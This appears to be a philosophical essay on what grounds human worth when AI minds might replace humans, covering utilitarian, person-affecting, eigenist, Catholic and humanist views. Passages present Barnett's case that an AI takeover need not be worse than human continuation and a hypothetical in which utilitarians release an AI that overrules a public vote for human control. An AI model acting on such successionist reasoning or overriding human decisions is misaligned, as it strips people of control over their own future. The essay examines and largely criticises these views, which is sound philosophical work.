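Chappell's main argument uses a character called Connie, who has two poisoned people in front of her and enough antidote for one. Total welfare will be the same whichever person she saves, so she is completely indifferent, as she would be between a $20 bill and two tens. He agrees that Connie is making a serious moral mistake. She treats people as fungible, or interchangeable, because the only thing she wants for its own sake is a high total.

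On Chappell's view, which he calls token-pluralistic utilitarianism, a better utilitarian treats each particular person's welfare as a separate final value. She wants this man's life to go well for his sake and that woman's for hers, and gives the two equal weight. Faced with Connie's choice, she feels torn, because whichever person she saves, she loses something that the rescue doesn't replace. By contrast, someone who spends $5 to get $10 has nothing to regret.

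In *Constitutive Instrumentality*, Chappell (2018) attributes to Connie the view that total welfare matters for its own sake and each person's share matters only as a means to it. The philosopher Seth Lazar suspects that nobody holds this view. Chappell quotes his objection that total welfare is simply everyone's welfare taken together, so nobody could value them in this way. But people do value some things like this. Chappell gives the example of a foot massage, where he wants the pleasure and doesn't care whether it comes from his left foot or his right. The mistake would be to treat two people's welfare as interchangeable in the same way.

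Chappell has shown that a utilitarian can care about individuals and still make trade-offs between them. In *Separate people have independent value*, he goes further and argues that respect for separate persons requires adding across them, because if each person matters independently, five people being tortured to death is five times as bad as one. His account tells a utilitarian what to regret, but it doesn't change her decisions. She may grieve for the one patient whose organs save five others, but if the total decides what she should do, she will still kill him. Chappell accepts that critics can object to such verdicts, and says only that they can no longer accuse utilitarians of treating the patient as a mere means.

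An account that grounds worth in welfare can avoid implying that people are strictly replaceable, because exchanging one person for another always involves a loss. But a large enough gain could outweigh that loss, and someone who still wanted to refuse the exchange would need another reason.

### Making people happy and making happy people

Johann Frick looks for that reason in the difference between helping people and creating them. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) defends an intuition that the philosopher Jan Narveson first discussed in 1967. A couple have a strong moral reason not to have a child if they know it would live in constant agony, but most people don't think that knowing a child would be happy gives them a moral reason to have it.

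Ordinary policy reflects the same intuition. Frick quotes the economist and philosopher John Broome, who points out that people saved by safer roads go on to have descendants, whose combined welfare would usually be far greater than their own. Yet nobody counts those descendants when valuing road safety.

Frick explains the intuition by comparing creating a person with making a promise. If I can't walk your dog tomorrow, I have a reason not to promise that I will, but being able to walk it gives me no reason to promise. A promise creates a standard, and I have reason to avoid failing that standard but no reason to create it just so that I can meet it. Needs work in the same way. Climbing Everest creates a need for oxygen, so lacking an oxygen mask is a reason not to climb, but owning one is not a reason to climb.

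He thinks that people's welfare matters because people matter, and that total utilitarians wrongly reverse this. If welfare matters for the sake of the person who has it, there is reason to provide it only if there is such a person. A child who never exists has no unmet claim to happiness. Neither do a hundred trillion possible digital minds, so their possible existence gives the people alive now no reason to make way for them.

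One weakness of the comparison is that keeping a promise seems good mainly because it avoids breaking one, whereas a happy life contains much that is good for the person living it. Many people are glad they were born, but few are glad that someone made them a promise merely because he later kept it. In *Against Conditional Beneficence*, Chappell also accuses Frick of conflating whether we value happiness for people's sake with whether we have reason to bring more happy people into existence. Someone could care about every existing person for her own sake and still think it would be good for more people to exist. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) also criticise the account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, although they find it more plausible than earlier ones.

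Frick's view faces a different difficulty in a case he himself wants to explain. Suppose a woman is going to have a child, and can have either a moderately happy child or a different, very happy one. Frick agrees with most people that she should choose the happier child, even though the less happy one would have no complaint. But if people have decided that there will be a next generation, and are choosing between human children and happier machines, similar reasoning seems to favour the machines. Frick's view protects people who exist, but to explain why humanity should continue, he turns in his last chapter to a separate argument that humanity has final value.

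### A billion humans or a hundred trillion digital minds

Numbers help show how far these views differ. Suppose one world contains a billion humans, each with a lifetime welfare of 80, and another contains 100 trillion digital minds, each with a lifetime welfare of 1. A life with a welfare of zero is no better for its owner than no life at all, so the digital minds' lives are only just worth living. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks describes a similar pair of worlds in *Eigenism*, without assigning welfare scores (Hendrycks, 2026).

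| View | Humans | Digital minds | Is replacement better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 80 billion | 100 trillion | Yes, by a factor of 1,250 |
| Average | 80 | 1 | No, far worse |
| Person-affecting, if someone kills the humans | Each loses the rest of a good life | Nobody who would have existed anyway gains | No, worse |
| Person-affecting, if the humans die naturally and childless | Nobody loses, if they didn't want children | Nobody who would have existed anyway gains | Neither better nor worse |

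On the total view, the outcome with the digital minds is much better, and it would still be better if each mind had a welfare of only 0.001. Adding Chappell's extra badness of death hardly strengthens the case for the humans. If every human death counted as a further loss of 1,000, the loss would come to 1.08 trillion, about one per cent of the gain.

Derek Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). For any large population with excellent lives, he argued, the total view implies that some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit found this very hard to accept, but a few philosophers accept it. Torbjörn Tännsjö, for example, thinks most people's lives are much closer to barely worth living than they like to believe, so the larger population's lives would be less bleak than readers imagine. Parfit's huge population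 was only a thought experiment, since no planet could feed it. But digital minds would need electricity and hardware rather than food, and whoever ran them could copy them in seconds.

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it doesn't rule out replacing humans. Replacing a billion people whose welfare is 80 with a single machine whose welfare is 81 would raise the average, so it would be an improvement on this view. Creating the 100 trillion digital minds would make things worse on this view, even if they never harmed or displaced anyone, because the average would fall from 80 to just over 1.

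Another option is to say that a life improves the world only if its welfare is above some level, say 10. The billion humans then contribute 70 each, while every digital mind makes the world worse by 9. But if each digital mind had a welfare of 11, the digital minds would contribute 100 trillion in total and the humans only 70 billion, so replacing the humans would again count as an improvement. The threshold also implies that creating someone with a welfare of 5, who would be glad to be alive, makes the world worse.

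Person-affecting views fit most people's reaction to killing a billion humans, because the victims lose a great deal and nobody who would exist anyway gains. They give no grounds for objection if the humans live out their lives in comfort, choose not to have children, and leave the planet to machines. Their implications also change once the digital minds exist. Suppose both populations are alive and there is enough power for only one. On a version of the view that adds up losses, shutting down the machines is a loss of 100 trillion, while letting the humans die is a loss of 80 billion. People who rely on this view to protect themselves therefore have a strong reason to be careful about creating the machines at all.

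### Utility monsters

The Repugnant Conclusion involves a huge number of lives with little welfare. Nozick raised the opposite problem with the "utility monster", an imagined being that gains far more from anything it takes than others lose by giving it up. If a megawatt-hour adds 1 unit of welfare to a human life and 1,000 units to the monster's, a utilitarian must keep sending power to the monster until its gains no longer exceed the humans' losses or the humans have nothing left.

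The average view has the same problem. Suppose a monster would gain a trillion units of welfare by reducing the lives of a billion humans from 80 units to 0. Average welfare would rise from about 80 to about 1,000.

Utilitarians used to answer that no such being exists. The more resources real people have, the less they benefit from getting more, so sharing resources widely usually does the most good. Digital minds might not have that limit. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such minds "super-beneficiaries" and argue that, in the long run, a world populated by them would have much greater total welfare than one populated by life as we know it.

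According to AI Frontiers, Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get the other 0.01 per cent, and don't recommend giving the machines everything. On the total view this loses very little value, because the machines give up only one ten-thousandth of their resources. It might also suit humans, since a ten-thousandth of a galaxy's resources is far more than humanity has now. The AI Frontiers essay compares the arrangement to keeping humans in a terrarium, and says that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and machines would almost certainly choose the machines.

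The complaint is a fair objection to the total view. The humans keep their share because it takes few resources, and if it took many, the theory alone would give them no right to it. But Shulman and Bostrom could accept the compromise partly because they aren't certain that the total view is correct, and people who are uncertain have a reason to avoid outcomes that would be terrible if they were wrong.

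### Whether welfare gives a reason to prefer humans

Matthew Barnett argues that someone who cares impartially about welfare has no special reason to want the future to belong to humans. He compares an AI takeover with an asteroid that wipes out all complex life. The asteroid would leave nobody to enjoy the next billion years, but if AIs killed or displaced humanity, a civilisation might continue and might contain as much welfare as a human one, or more. People who consider the two disasters equally bad must be assuming either that the machines' lives would be worth less or that the human species matters as such. Barnett thinks they often assume the latter without saying so, and he calls this speciesism.

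He calls human extinction a devastating tragedy because billions of people would lose their lives. He claims that the tragedy consists in what happens to those people, not in the loss of everything good that the future might have held.

Utilitarians can reply that the machines might not be conscious, or might care about things that produce little welfare. Barnett answers that nobody has shown this, and that without evidence the machines are just as likely to do better than humans as worse. But if humans survive, they can still create digital minds after finding good evidence that such minds can flourish, whereas if humans die and the machines feel nothing, nobody will be left to notice the mistake and correct it. A utilitarian who is unsure therefore has a reason to keep humans around for now, but this doesn't show that humans matter more.

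Barnett also compares the takeover with the ordinary passing of generations, in which one group of people replaces another. The comparison is helpful for thinking about the distant future, since everyone alive today will be dead in 150 years unless medicine changes greatly. It works less well for the takeover itself, because younger generations don't usually kill older ones to take their property.

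On welfare, Barnett seems to be right. The capacity to suffer and flourish gives each living person a strong claim not to be killed, but it gives nobody a reason to prefer human children to equally happy successors of some other kind. People who want humanity to continue must appeal to something else, such as particular attachments, or show that the successors wouldn't be as happy.

### The charge against utilitarians in AI companies

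The essayists in AI Frontiers think this conclusion is dangerous as well as mistaken. They argue that total utilitarianism is common among people who build AI, and that these people might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful machines. In one of their scenarios, the public votes to keep humans in control. Some utilitarians see this as a disaster for future welfare, so they release an AI that can overrule the vote. The essayists want the American government to treat the theory's influence as an "insider threat".

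Their account of the theory is largely accurate, but their evidence about people is thin. They cite the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who guesses that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because it would be fitter to survive. Much of their other evidence concerns friendships, marriages and shared houses among people linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The essayists admit that perhaps none of the people they name would endorse extinction. A government that screened engineers for their moral philosophy would also need a way to tell a committed utilitarian from someone who merely finds the theory interesting.

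### Weighting welfare by connection

The essay recommends Hendrycks's eigenism as an alternative. Hendrycks keeps the idea that welfare is what ultimately matters but gives up impartiality. On his view, an agent should multiply each being's welfare (w) by how closely that being is connected with the agent (c) and add up the results: S = Σ(c × w). An egoist gives himself a c of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same c. Hendrycks thinks the right values lie between these extremes.

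Hendrycks defines connectedness as shared information. A wife is highly connected with her husband because she carries years of private memories that exist nowhere else. When many beings carry the same information, such as a common language, they divide the credit for it. A community can also use the formula by asking who carries its history, laws and relationships. Hendrycks imagines a mayor of Chicago who could sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a utility monster. A strict utilitarian would have to approve if the machine's bliss were intense enough, but Hendrycks thinks the mayor would be betraying the people she serves.

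The same rule blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose that a tenth of what makes up a community of a billion people is generic, and that 100 trillion digital minds, each with a welfare of 1, share only that tenth. The community starts with a score of 80. When the digital minds arrive, they get nearly all the credit for the generic tenth, so the welfare counted for that tenth drops from 80 to about 1, and the community's score falls to about 72. If they replaced the humans altogether, the score would fall to 0.1. Adding more digital minds would make no difference, because they would only divide the same tenth into smaller shares.

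The result would change if the newcomers were very happy. With the same overlap of one tenth, replacing the humans would raise the score if each machine had a welfare above 800. Hendrycks avoids this in the Chicago case by supposing that the monster has no connection with the city. But engineers train AI systems on human writing, so such systems would share at least a language and much of their culture with the people they replaced. Eigenism therefore makes it harder to justify replacing humans with a utility monster, but does not rule it out.

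The formula also weights human beings very unequally. In Hendrycks's illustrative estimates for a typical person, a parent has a connectedness of 0.026 and a close AI companion, if it is sentient, has 0.070. The family dog has 0.0038, about six billion times the figure for a foreign stranger. Hendrycks says the estimates are rough, and he adds other reasons not to harm strangers, including the value of living among people who condemn cruelty. Those reasons depend on what the agent stands to lose. A man who has no family or friends and lives in a country the agent will never visit has almost no weight of his own in the formula, though he can suffer as much as anyone else.

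## Worth given by God

Jews and Christians have long held that God cares about every human being, including the stranger who counts for almost nothing in Hendrycks's formula. In the first chapter of Genesis, God makes human beings, male and female, in his own image. Egyptian and Mesopotamian writers had called kings the images of gods, but Genesis applies the phrase to all people. A later chapter forbids shedding human blood because God made humans in his image.

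### Three readings of the image of God

Theologians disagree about what it means for humans to be made in God's image. For most of Christian history, they identified the image with a capacity, usually reason or free will. Others say it is a relation with God and other people, or a task God has given humans. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note comparing artificial and human intelligence, has passages that support each of these views.

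Paragraphs 13 to 15 concern reason, which sets humans apart from other animals. The Vatican uses "rational" broadly here, to cover loving, choosing and desiring as well as thinking. Rachels's argument from Darwin was aimed at the view that humans are the image of God because they can reason. That view is also hard to apply to newborns, who can't yet reason, and to machines, since one that reasoned better than any human might seem to be a better image of God.

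The Swiss theologian Karl Barth preferred the second reading, partly because Genesis mentions male and female immediately after the image. In paragraphs 18 to 20, the Vatican describes humans as made for communion with God and each other, and quotes St Paul's remark that someone who understands all mysteries but has no love is nothing, which would apply to a brilliant machine too. But if people bear the image only while they can love and respond, a man with advanced dementia may lose it. The relation includes everyone only if God's side of it is enough, just as parents can love a baby who doesn't yet know them.

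Many biblical scholars favour the third reading. Ancient kings put up statues of themselves in distant provinces to represent their rule, and on this view humans represent God on earth by looking after it. Paragraphs 24 and 25 of the note describe this work as "tilling" and "keeping" creation. This reading is closest to the scaffolding claim, because a machine might one day do the job better. The Vatican answers that God had nothing to gain from creating anyone. It quotes the medieval theologian Bonaventure, who wrote that God creates "not to increase his glory, but to show it forth and to communicate it". In 1965 the bishops at the Second Vatican Council called humans the only creature on earth that God willed for its own sake, so on this teaching God didn't make humans for the sake of the work they do.

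### Wolterstorff's argument from God's love

In *Justice: Rights and Wrongs* (2008), the American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff bases his argument for human rights on how God relates to humans. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. A right is a legitimate claim to treatment that fits one's worth, and a human right is one that a person has simply because she is human.
2. If every human has such rights, every human must have the worth that grounds them.
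3. No capacity can supply this worth, because some humans lack each of the capacities that philosophers have proposed.
4. God loves every human being equally and permanently.
5. God's love gives worth to whoever receives it.
6. Every human therefore has equal worth, and human rights are what respect for that worth requires.

The third step mainly targets Kant and his followers. *Does God Ground Human Rights?*, a blog essay on Wolterstorff's later work, quotes his example of a woman in a permanent coma, who has a right "not to be mutilated for the pleasure of the mutilator". She can't reason or choose. She also feels nothing, so it is hard to explain in terms of welfare how the mutilator wrongs her, especially if nobody else ever finds out. According to The Immanent Frame's *The paucity of secularism?* (2009), Wolterstorff concluded that the only workable ground was the image of God together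 with God's love for each human being.

Wolterstorff's fifth step depends on understanding love as attachment, which its object doesn't have to earn. Love that responds to excellence, as when a man loves a sonata because it is beautiful, would favour the gifted. In First Things' *Righting Wrongs and Wronging Rights*, a reviewer repeats a colleague's comparison with *The Velveteen Rabbit*, the children's story in which a boy's love makes a shabby toy rabbit real. Unlike the boy's love, God's extends to everybody and never ends.

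The argument supports a conditional conclusion. The blog post *Wolterstorff on Rights Grounded in Respect of Worth 3.2.7* (2009) objects that Wolterstorff offers no case for the fourth step, and quotes his admission that "My argument has been hypothetical." He claimed to have shown only that people who already hold certain beliefs about God have a ground for human rights. If the third step is right, that is still a substantial result, because believers can explain something their rivals can't. But anyone who uses the argument to show that humans really do have this worth faces all the usual objections to belief in God. One is especially awkward here, because a God who loves everyone equally has allowed some children to die in agony and others to live happily to ninety. Christians commonly reply that God will make up for such losses after death.

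### What the Catholic Church teaches

The Catholic Church reaches a similar conclusion but explains it differently. In April 2024 its doctrinal office issued *Dignitas Infinita*, a declaration that opens with the claim that every human person has an infinite dignity, grounded in his or her very being. The word "infinite" comes from Pope John Paul II, who used it at a meeting for people with disabilities. It means that no circumstance can limit a person's dignity. If it referred to a quantity, five people together would have no more dignity than one.

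Paragraphs 7 and 8 distinguish four senses of "dignity".

- **Ontological dignity** belongs to a person simply because she exists and God wills, creates and loves her. Nothing can remove it.
- **Moral dignity** depends on how people use their freedom. A torturer loses it.
- **Social dignity** depends on living conditions. A family sleeping in a doorway lacks it.
- **Existential dignity** concerns how people experience their own lives. A man in a comfortable house may feel that addiction has left him without it.

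When people say that a patient has "lost her dignity", they usually mean her existential dignity. A torturer keeps his ontological dignity, so the declaration condemns the death penalty even for the worst criminals.

The Church also refuses to base dignity on what someone can do. It says in paragraph 11 that the image of God doesn't refer to the soul or its intellectual abilities. In paragraph 24 it criticises people who reserve dignity for those capable of reasoning, because they would leave out the unborn, dependent old people and people with mental disabilities. The Church requires only that someone belong to the human species, which Singer and Rachels would call speciesism. It answers more fully in paragraph 9 with the classical definition of a person as an "individual substance of a rational nature". On this definition, an unconscious woman is still a being of a rational kind, although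 she can't exercise her reason. Wolterstorff doubted that this was enough, since it isn't obvious why a trait typical of a kind should give worth to a member who lacks it.

*Antiqua et Nova* applies this teaching to machines. In paragraph 34, the Vatican warns that treating human and artificial intelligence as nearly equivalent may lead people to value one another for the work they can perform. It says a person's worth doesn't depend on skills, achievements or success. Winters's phrase "lower value, human capital" comes close to the attitude the Vatican warns against.

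Much of the rest of the note concerns what AI lacks, including a body, moral discernment and real empathy. Advances in AI could more easily prove these claims wrong. For example, the Vatican writes that AI has no physical body, but engineers already use AI to control robots. The argument in paragraph 34 would be unaffected even if all of these claims were wrong, because it doesn't base human worth on doing something that machines can't.

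Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, is about AI. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is dated 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports on the presentation ten days later, where Leo said that "every person is unique and irreplaceable". Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the doctrinal office, repeated that every human being has infinite dignity. Cardinal Michael Czerny said that Christianity's most original contribution to the debate is the conviction that people always exceed "the sum of their achievements, their data profiles and any possible technical simulation".

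Anna Rowlands, a political theologian at Durham University, said that the encyclical also challenges the idea that AI can "save" humanity. Fernández quoted a passage in which Leo describes humanity as carrying lessons "etched like scars" from its freedom, falls and disappointments. Paul and Cox treated suffering as a reason to look forward to machine successors, whereas Leo counts what people have learned through failure among the things a machine can't replicate. One can think that a person's history helps to make her who she is and still want to cure everything that hurts her, though a parent whose child has leukaemia may find any praise of scars hard to hear.

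The claim that people are irreplaceable follows naturally from this kind of account. In a parable of Jesus that the Vatican cites in *Dignitas Infinita*, a shepherd with a hundred sheep goes looking for the one that is lost. The other ninety-nine don't make up for it, and presumably buying a replacement wouldn't either. If God loves each person in this way, a happier or cleverer substitute wouldn't make up for the loss of a person.

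### Whether the worth is the person's own

Worth that depends on God's love may seem to belong to God rather than to the person. A stranger who finds the velveteen rabbit on a train has a reason to return it because the boy is distressed, but he owes nothing to the rabbit itself. If humans are like the rabbit, someone who tortures a prisoner wrongs God by damaging what God loves, but does not wrong the prisoner.

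Wolterstorff can reply that love sometimes changes the standing of the one who receives it. The Christian Century's reviewer notes that Wolterstorff describes God's love as a desire for friendship with each human being. If a much-admired judge chooses a lonely clerk as her friend, the friendship honours him and gives him a standing of his own. Someone who then sneers at him insults him as well as her. Unlike the rabbit, the clerk also has his own life, so he can be wronged.

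The Catholic reply is that God gives people their dignity by creating them. *Dignitas Infinita* describes dignity as something God bestows (paragraph 11) and as intrinsic (paragraph 15). Both can be true if God is the cause of a person's dignity and her human nature is its basis. In the same way, a woman's eye colour is her own even though she got it from her parents.

This reply answers the objection, but it makes God's role less distinctive. If human nature grounds dignity, an atheist who recognises that nature can believe in dignity too, and disagree with theists only about where humans came from. Wolterstorff gives God's love a larger role, because he holds that the love itself grounds dignity.

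The Vatican rejects the first premise of the biomass argument because it teaches that humans aren't reducible to matter. The Church accepts that human bodies may have evolved but holds that God creates each soul directly, a claim that biology can't confirm. Wolterstorff's argument doesn't require humans to have souls, because God could love a creature made entirely of atoms and it would still have worth.

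### The Euthyphro problem

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Critics of Wolterstorff ask a similar question about human beings. If God loves humans because they have worth, they had it before he loved them, and something other than his love must explain it. If they have worth only because God loves them, he might have loved another species instead, such as beetles, and humans would have had no dignity to violate.

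Many believers answer that God couldn't have failed to love humans, because love is part of his character. His love needn't respond to human merits, just as a mother doesn't inspect her newborn for good qualities before loving him. The critic can then ask why God's loving character gives humans a dignity that it doesn't give beetles. The Vatican's own *Dignitas Infinita* teaches in paragraph 28 that God wills every creature and that each has its own value. If some feature of humans explains the difference, that feature looks like the real ground of their dignity.

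That last inference is unjustified. Suppose a couple adopt a girl because she has lost her parents. Her loss is their reason for adopting her, but her right to inherit their house comes from the adoption, since other orphans have no such right. Similarly, God might love humans for a reason, perhaps because they belong to a kind that can be friends with him, but that reason wouldn't give them equal dignity without his love.

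The adoption example doesn't solve the other half of the problem, because the couple could have adopted nobody. If God was equally free, humans are fortunate to have dignity and could have lacked it. Some believers accept this and point out that human existence is also a gift that God need not have given. They then have to explain why torturing people whom God didn't love would be wrong. They can answer, as Singer would, that the pain would still be bad for the victims, but then at least part of what makes torture wrong doesn't depend on God's love. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that all human worth comes from God than against the claim that God's love adds an equal and permanent standing to whatever worth humans would have had anyway.

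### What the account offers to people who don't believe

In a recorded talk, Wolterstorff says that many atheists are highly moral and that some can give an account of morality in Kant's terms. He is less confident about natural rights, an idea he traces to medieval Christendom, and wonders whether it can last without belief in God. *Justice and theism*, in The Immanent Frame, summarizes his book and attributes to him the stronger view that support for human rights would probably erode.

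The prediction that respect for rights will erode as belief in God fades could be true even if God doesn't exist. The evidence so far is hard to interpret. Few people in Denmark attend church regularly, and Danish law protects rights well, but a defender of Wolterstorff can reply that habits outlast the beliefs that produced them. Erosion wouldn't prove that the belief was true either, since fear of hell could lead people to return lost wallets even if hell didn't exist.

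The Catholic Church holds, in paragraphs 1 and 6 of *Dignitas Infinita*, that reason alone can recognise human dignity, and that faith confirms and clarifies it. But it gives little support for this. Paragraph 6 asserts that humans have an intrinsic worth superior to that of material objects, which is what a defender of the biomass claim denies. Paragraph 24 warns that without an ontological ground, respect for dignity would depend on "varying and arbitrary judgments". That is a reason to want such a ground to exist, but it doesn't show that one does.

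*Not a foundation but a raft* (2009), published by The Immanent Frame, argues that tying rights to one Christian conception of God raises more questions than it answers. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain had suggested a practical way around this difficulty in the 1940s, when he took part in discussions that preceded the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He thought people with incompatible beliefs could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them to agree on the reasons. *Must secular rights fail?*, also published by The Immanent Frame, sides with the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who criticised Maritain's version of a shared charter, and argues that such projects are bound to fail.

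Secular accounts reach several of the Church's conclusions through different arguments. Like the Church, Kant holds that people's worth doesn't depend on the work they can do, and Regan holds that people with learning disabilities have equal value. Korsgaard agrees with the Vatican that other animals don't exist only for human use. Religious and secular thinkers can condemn torture together without agreeing on whether God exists.

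The Catholic Church and many secular defenders of human dignity disagree about abortion and euthanasia because they have different reasons for believing in dignity. Paragraph 34 of *Dignitas Infinita* lists both alongside murder and genocide as offences against life, because the Church believes that the embryo and the dying patient have the same dignity as everyone else. Many secular defenders think that an embryo doesn't yet have dignity, and that respecting a dying patient may include respecting her considered wish for help to end her life.

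## Worth grounded in shared humanity and attachment

Kant bases human worth on reason, the utilitarians on welfare and the Catholic Church on God. Some philosophers think that human worth needs no explanation of this kind. A firefighter who learns that there are people in a burning building goes in because they are human beings, without asking how well they reason or how much they would enjoy the rest of their lives. Defenders of this view often call it humanism, and its critics call it speciesism.

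### Singer's comparison with racism

Singer took the word "speciesism" from Richard Ryder, as Philosophy Now's *Further Animal Liberation* notes, and made it famous. *Science and Speciesism* quotes his definition, "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species and against others. He compares this bias with racism.

1. Comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them.
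2. A racist violates this principle by giving more weight to the interests of people of his own race.
3. Someone who gives more weight to human interests merely because they are human violates it in the same way.
4. If that is what makes racism wrong, favouring humans is wrong too.

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer suggested asking scientists who experiment on animals whether they would do the same experiment on an orphaned human baby with severe and permanent brain damage. The baby is no more aware than a laboratory monkey and has no parents to grieve for her. A scientist who would use the monkey but not the baby seems to be relying on species alone. Larry Page later made the same accusation about favoring humans over machines.

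The argument works well against anyone who thinks a given pain is worse when the sufferer has human DNA, but few people who would refuse to use the baby think that. They think they owe her something as a fellow human being, and the question is whether they are justified in thinking so.

### Williams on the human point of view

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended shared humanity as a basis for valuing human lives in his posthumous 2006 essay *The Human Prejudice*. He separated the claim that humans are important to the universe from the claim that they are important to other humans. He rejected the first because the universe has no point of view, so nothing is important to it. The second can still be true. A firefighter who runs into a burning building to save people is not claiming that they matter to the universe.

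Williams then turned the point against his critics, accusing them of "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe", according to a description of his lecture that the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice* reproduces. Suppose a critic says that being human doesn't matter but self-awareness does. Williams would ask why. If the critic answers that self-awareness ranks high in the scheme of things, they have brought back the cosmic standard that Williams rejected. If they answer that humans care about self-awareness, they haven't explained why that concern counts but humans' concern for one another as humans doesn't.

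Singer can escape this dilemma, at least for pain, because a dog's pain is bad from the dog's point of view, which is neither the universe's nor ours. Williams doubted that people should give all suffering equal weight, though he did not deny that animals suffer or that people should care about it. He imagined an ideal observer who took in every creature's pain at once, and he thought that anyone who really felt all of it and acted on it would destroy the planet if they could. The limits on human sympathy are therefore part of what makes a human life possible. A utilitarian can reply that the observer should take in the planet's pleasures as well, and that suffering still matters even if nobody could bear to feel all of it. Williams's example shows that people couldn't live by perfect impartiality, but not that every limit on their sympathy is justified.

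### The benevolent aliens

Williams's best-known argument imagines visitors from space who are much wiser than we are. He varied the story several times.

In one version the aliens are kind and helpful but so disgusting that nobody can get used to them, and they want to live among us. In another they are fairly pleasant-looking and have learned from long experience of running peaceful societies that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble. They propose to remove our prejudices, and some of our cultural peculiarities, without hurting anyone. Williams could understand humans joining them because resistance was hopeless, but he asked whether opponents of speciesism would want humans to join them on principle.

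In the last version, the aliens are fair-minded and know our history. They conclude that we can't reform and that this part of the universe won't improve until someone removes us. Williams did not claim that wise aliens would think this, or that a critic of speciesism would have to agree. But if the critic hesitated, how could she be sure that her hesitation wasn't more of the prejudice she condemned? Williams thought the only question left was "Which side are you on?"

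*Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a Speaking of Research blog post that defends experiments on animals, applies this question to malevolent aliens who attack Earth. That makes the question too easy, because anyone may resist an unjust attack, and an impartial judge would side with the victims. Williams needed aliens who were right about the total good, and he thought humans could refuse them without first proving that humans were better. His story therefore anticipates the strongest form of successionism, in which machines would make better use of the planet.

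### Replies from Singer and Savulescu

In the 2011 edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer objected that people usually ask "Which side are you on?" to silence dissent. Governments at war and leaders in ethnic and religious conflicts ask it of anyone who doubts that their own group is in the right. Singer thought we should side with whoever is doing what is right. He found it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could decide that humanity had to be removed. But if that really were the only way to avoid much greater misery and injustice, he thought we should overcome our loyalty to the species.

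Singer's answer is consistent, and the dispute is largely about what "right" means. If it means producing the best total, his answer follows. A Kantian could reject the aliens' plan on impartial grounds, because killing people for a better universe uses them merely as means. Many people who side with humanity in Williams's story may be responding to this wrong, and would be just as appalled if humans exterminated the aliens.

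*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against several further objections from the bioethicist Julian Savulescu. One is that Williams relied on a disputed theory of reasons. Williams had long argued that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with things she already cares about. On that theory, a human who cares about humanity and nothing else would have no reason to welcome the aliens. Many philosophers reject the theory because it seems to imply that a sufficiently cruel man has no reason to stop being cruel. But defending humanism requires only the claim that concern for fellow humans can be a good reason, which someone could accept while believing that other reasons apply to everybody.

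Savulescu also objected that species membership is arbitrary. Nobody chooses her species, and the boundaries between species depend partly on which definition biologists use. If gene editing protected a girl from most diseases but left her unable to have children with unmodified people, she would belong to a new species on one common definition. Her parents would have no less reason to love her, and her teachers no less reason to treat her fairly.

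The girl's case is awkward for anyone who thinks that moral worth depends on biological category. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) reports that defenders of genetic enhancement make the same point when they argue that belonging to *Homo sapiens* has no moral importance in itself. A humanist can answer that "human" ordinarily means one of us, someone with human parents and a human childhood, and that the girl is plainly one of us. This answer includes the girl, but it also makes the boundary less sharp, leaving room to ask whether an artificial mind could one day belong too.

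### Whether the defence would excuse racial loyalty

The most serious objection is Savulescu's complaint that Williams underestimated how similar speciesism is to racism. If loyalty to one's own kind needs no further justification, a white supremacist could claim the same right to favor white people.

Williams replied that racists rarely treat race as a sufficient reason. A landlord who turns away a black family may say, if asked why, that they would be noisy or fall behind with the rent. Those claims are false or unfounded, and when one is refuted he looks for another, which suggests that he is making excuses. The firefighter, by contrast, doesn't need a theory about how well-behaved humans are, because her real reason is that they're human beings.

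This difference is real, but it doesn't apply to every racist. Another landlord might say calmly that he has nothing against the family and simply prefers his own kind. He has made no factual mistake. Williams's argument that the universe takes no sides doesn't count against him either, since it applies to races as much as to species.

To condemn the landlord, we need to distinguish favouring some people from denying others what they are due. A mother may spend her savings on her own daughter's piano lessons, but she may not steal from another child to pay for them. The landlord's loyalty wrongs the family because it denies them a home on equal terms. If this is the right limit on loyalty, it also applies to loyalty to humanity. Humans could then prefer a human future, but they would not be entitled to torture a monkey, or a machine that could suffer. This limit comes from what the family,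 the monkey or the machine is owed, not from loyalty, so Williams's view needs an account such as Kant's or Singer's to explain the limit.

The limit also doesn't explain why people accept some kinds of partiality and reject others. Most people would object to a man who left his money to a fund for white children only, even if no other child had any right to it, but not to a man who left it to his own children. One explanation is that a family consists of people who have looked after one another, whereas racial solidarity has mostly served to oppress other people. Loyalty to humanity has a mixed record in this respect. It has usually widened concern between humans, because people who opposed slavery could appeal to the humanity they shared with the slaves, but its record towards other animals is much worse.

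### The nun on the ward

The Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita thinks racism goes deeper than false beliefs or unfair preferences. In *A Common Humanity* (1999), he describes a woman he calls M, whose child has recently died. She watches a television documentary about the Vietnam War that shows Vietnamese women grieving for their children. At first she seems to recognise their grief, but then she says it is different for them because they can simply have more children.

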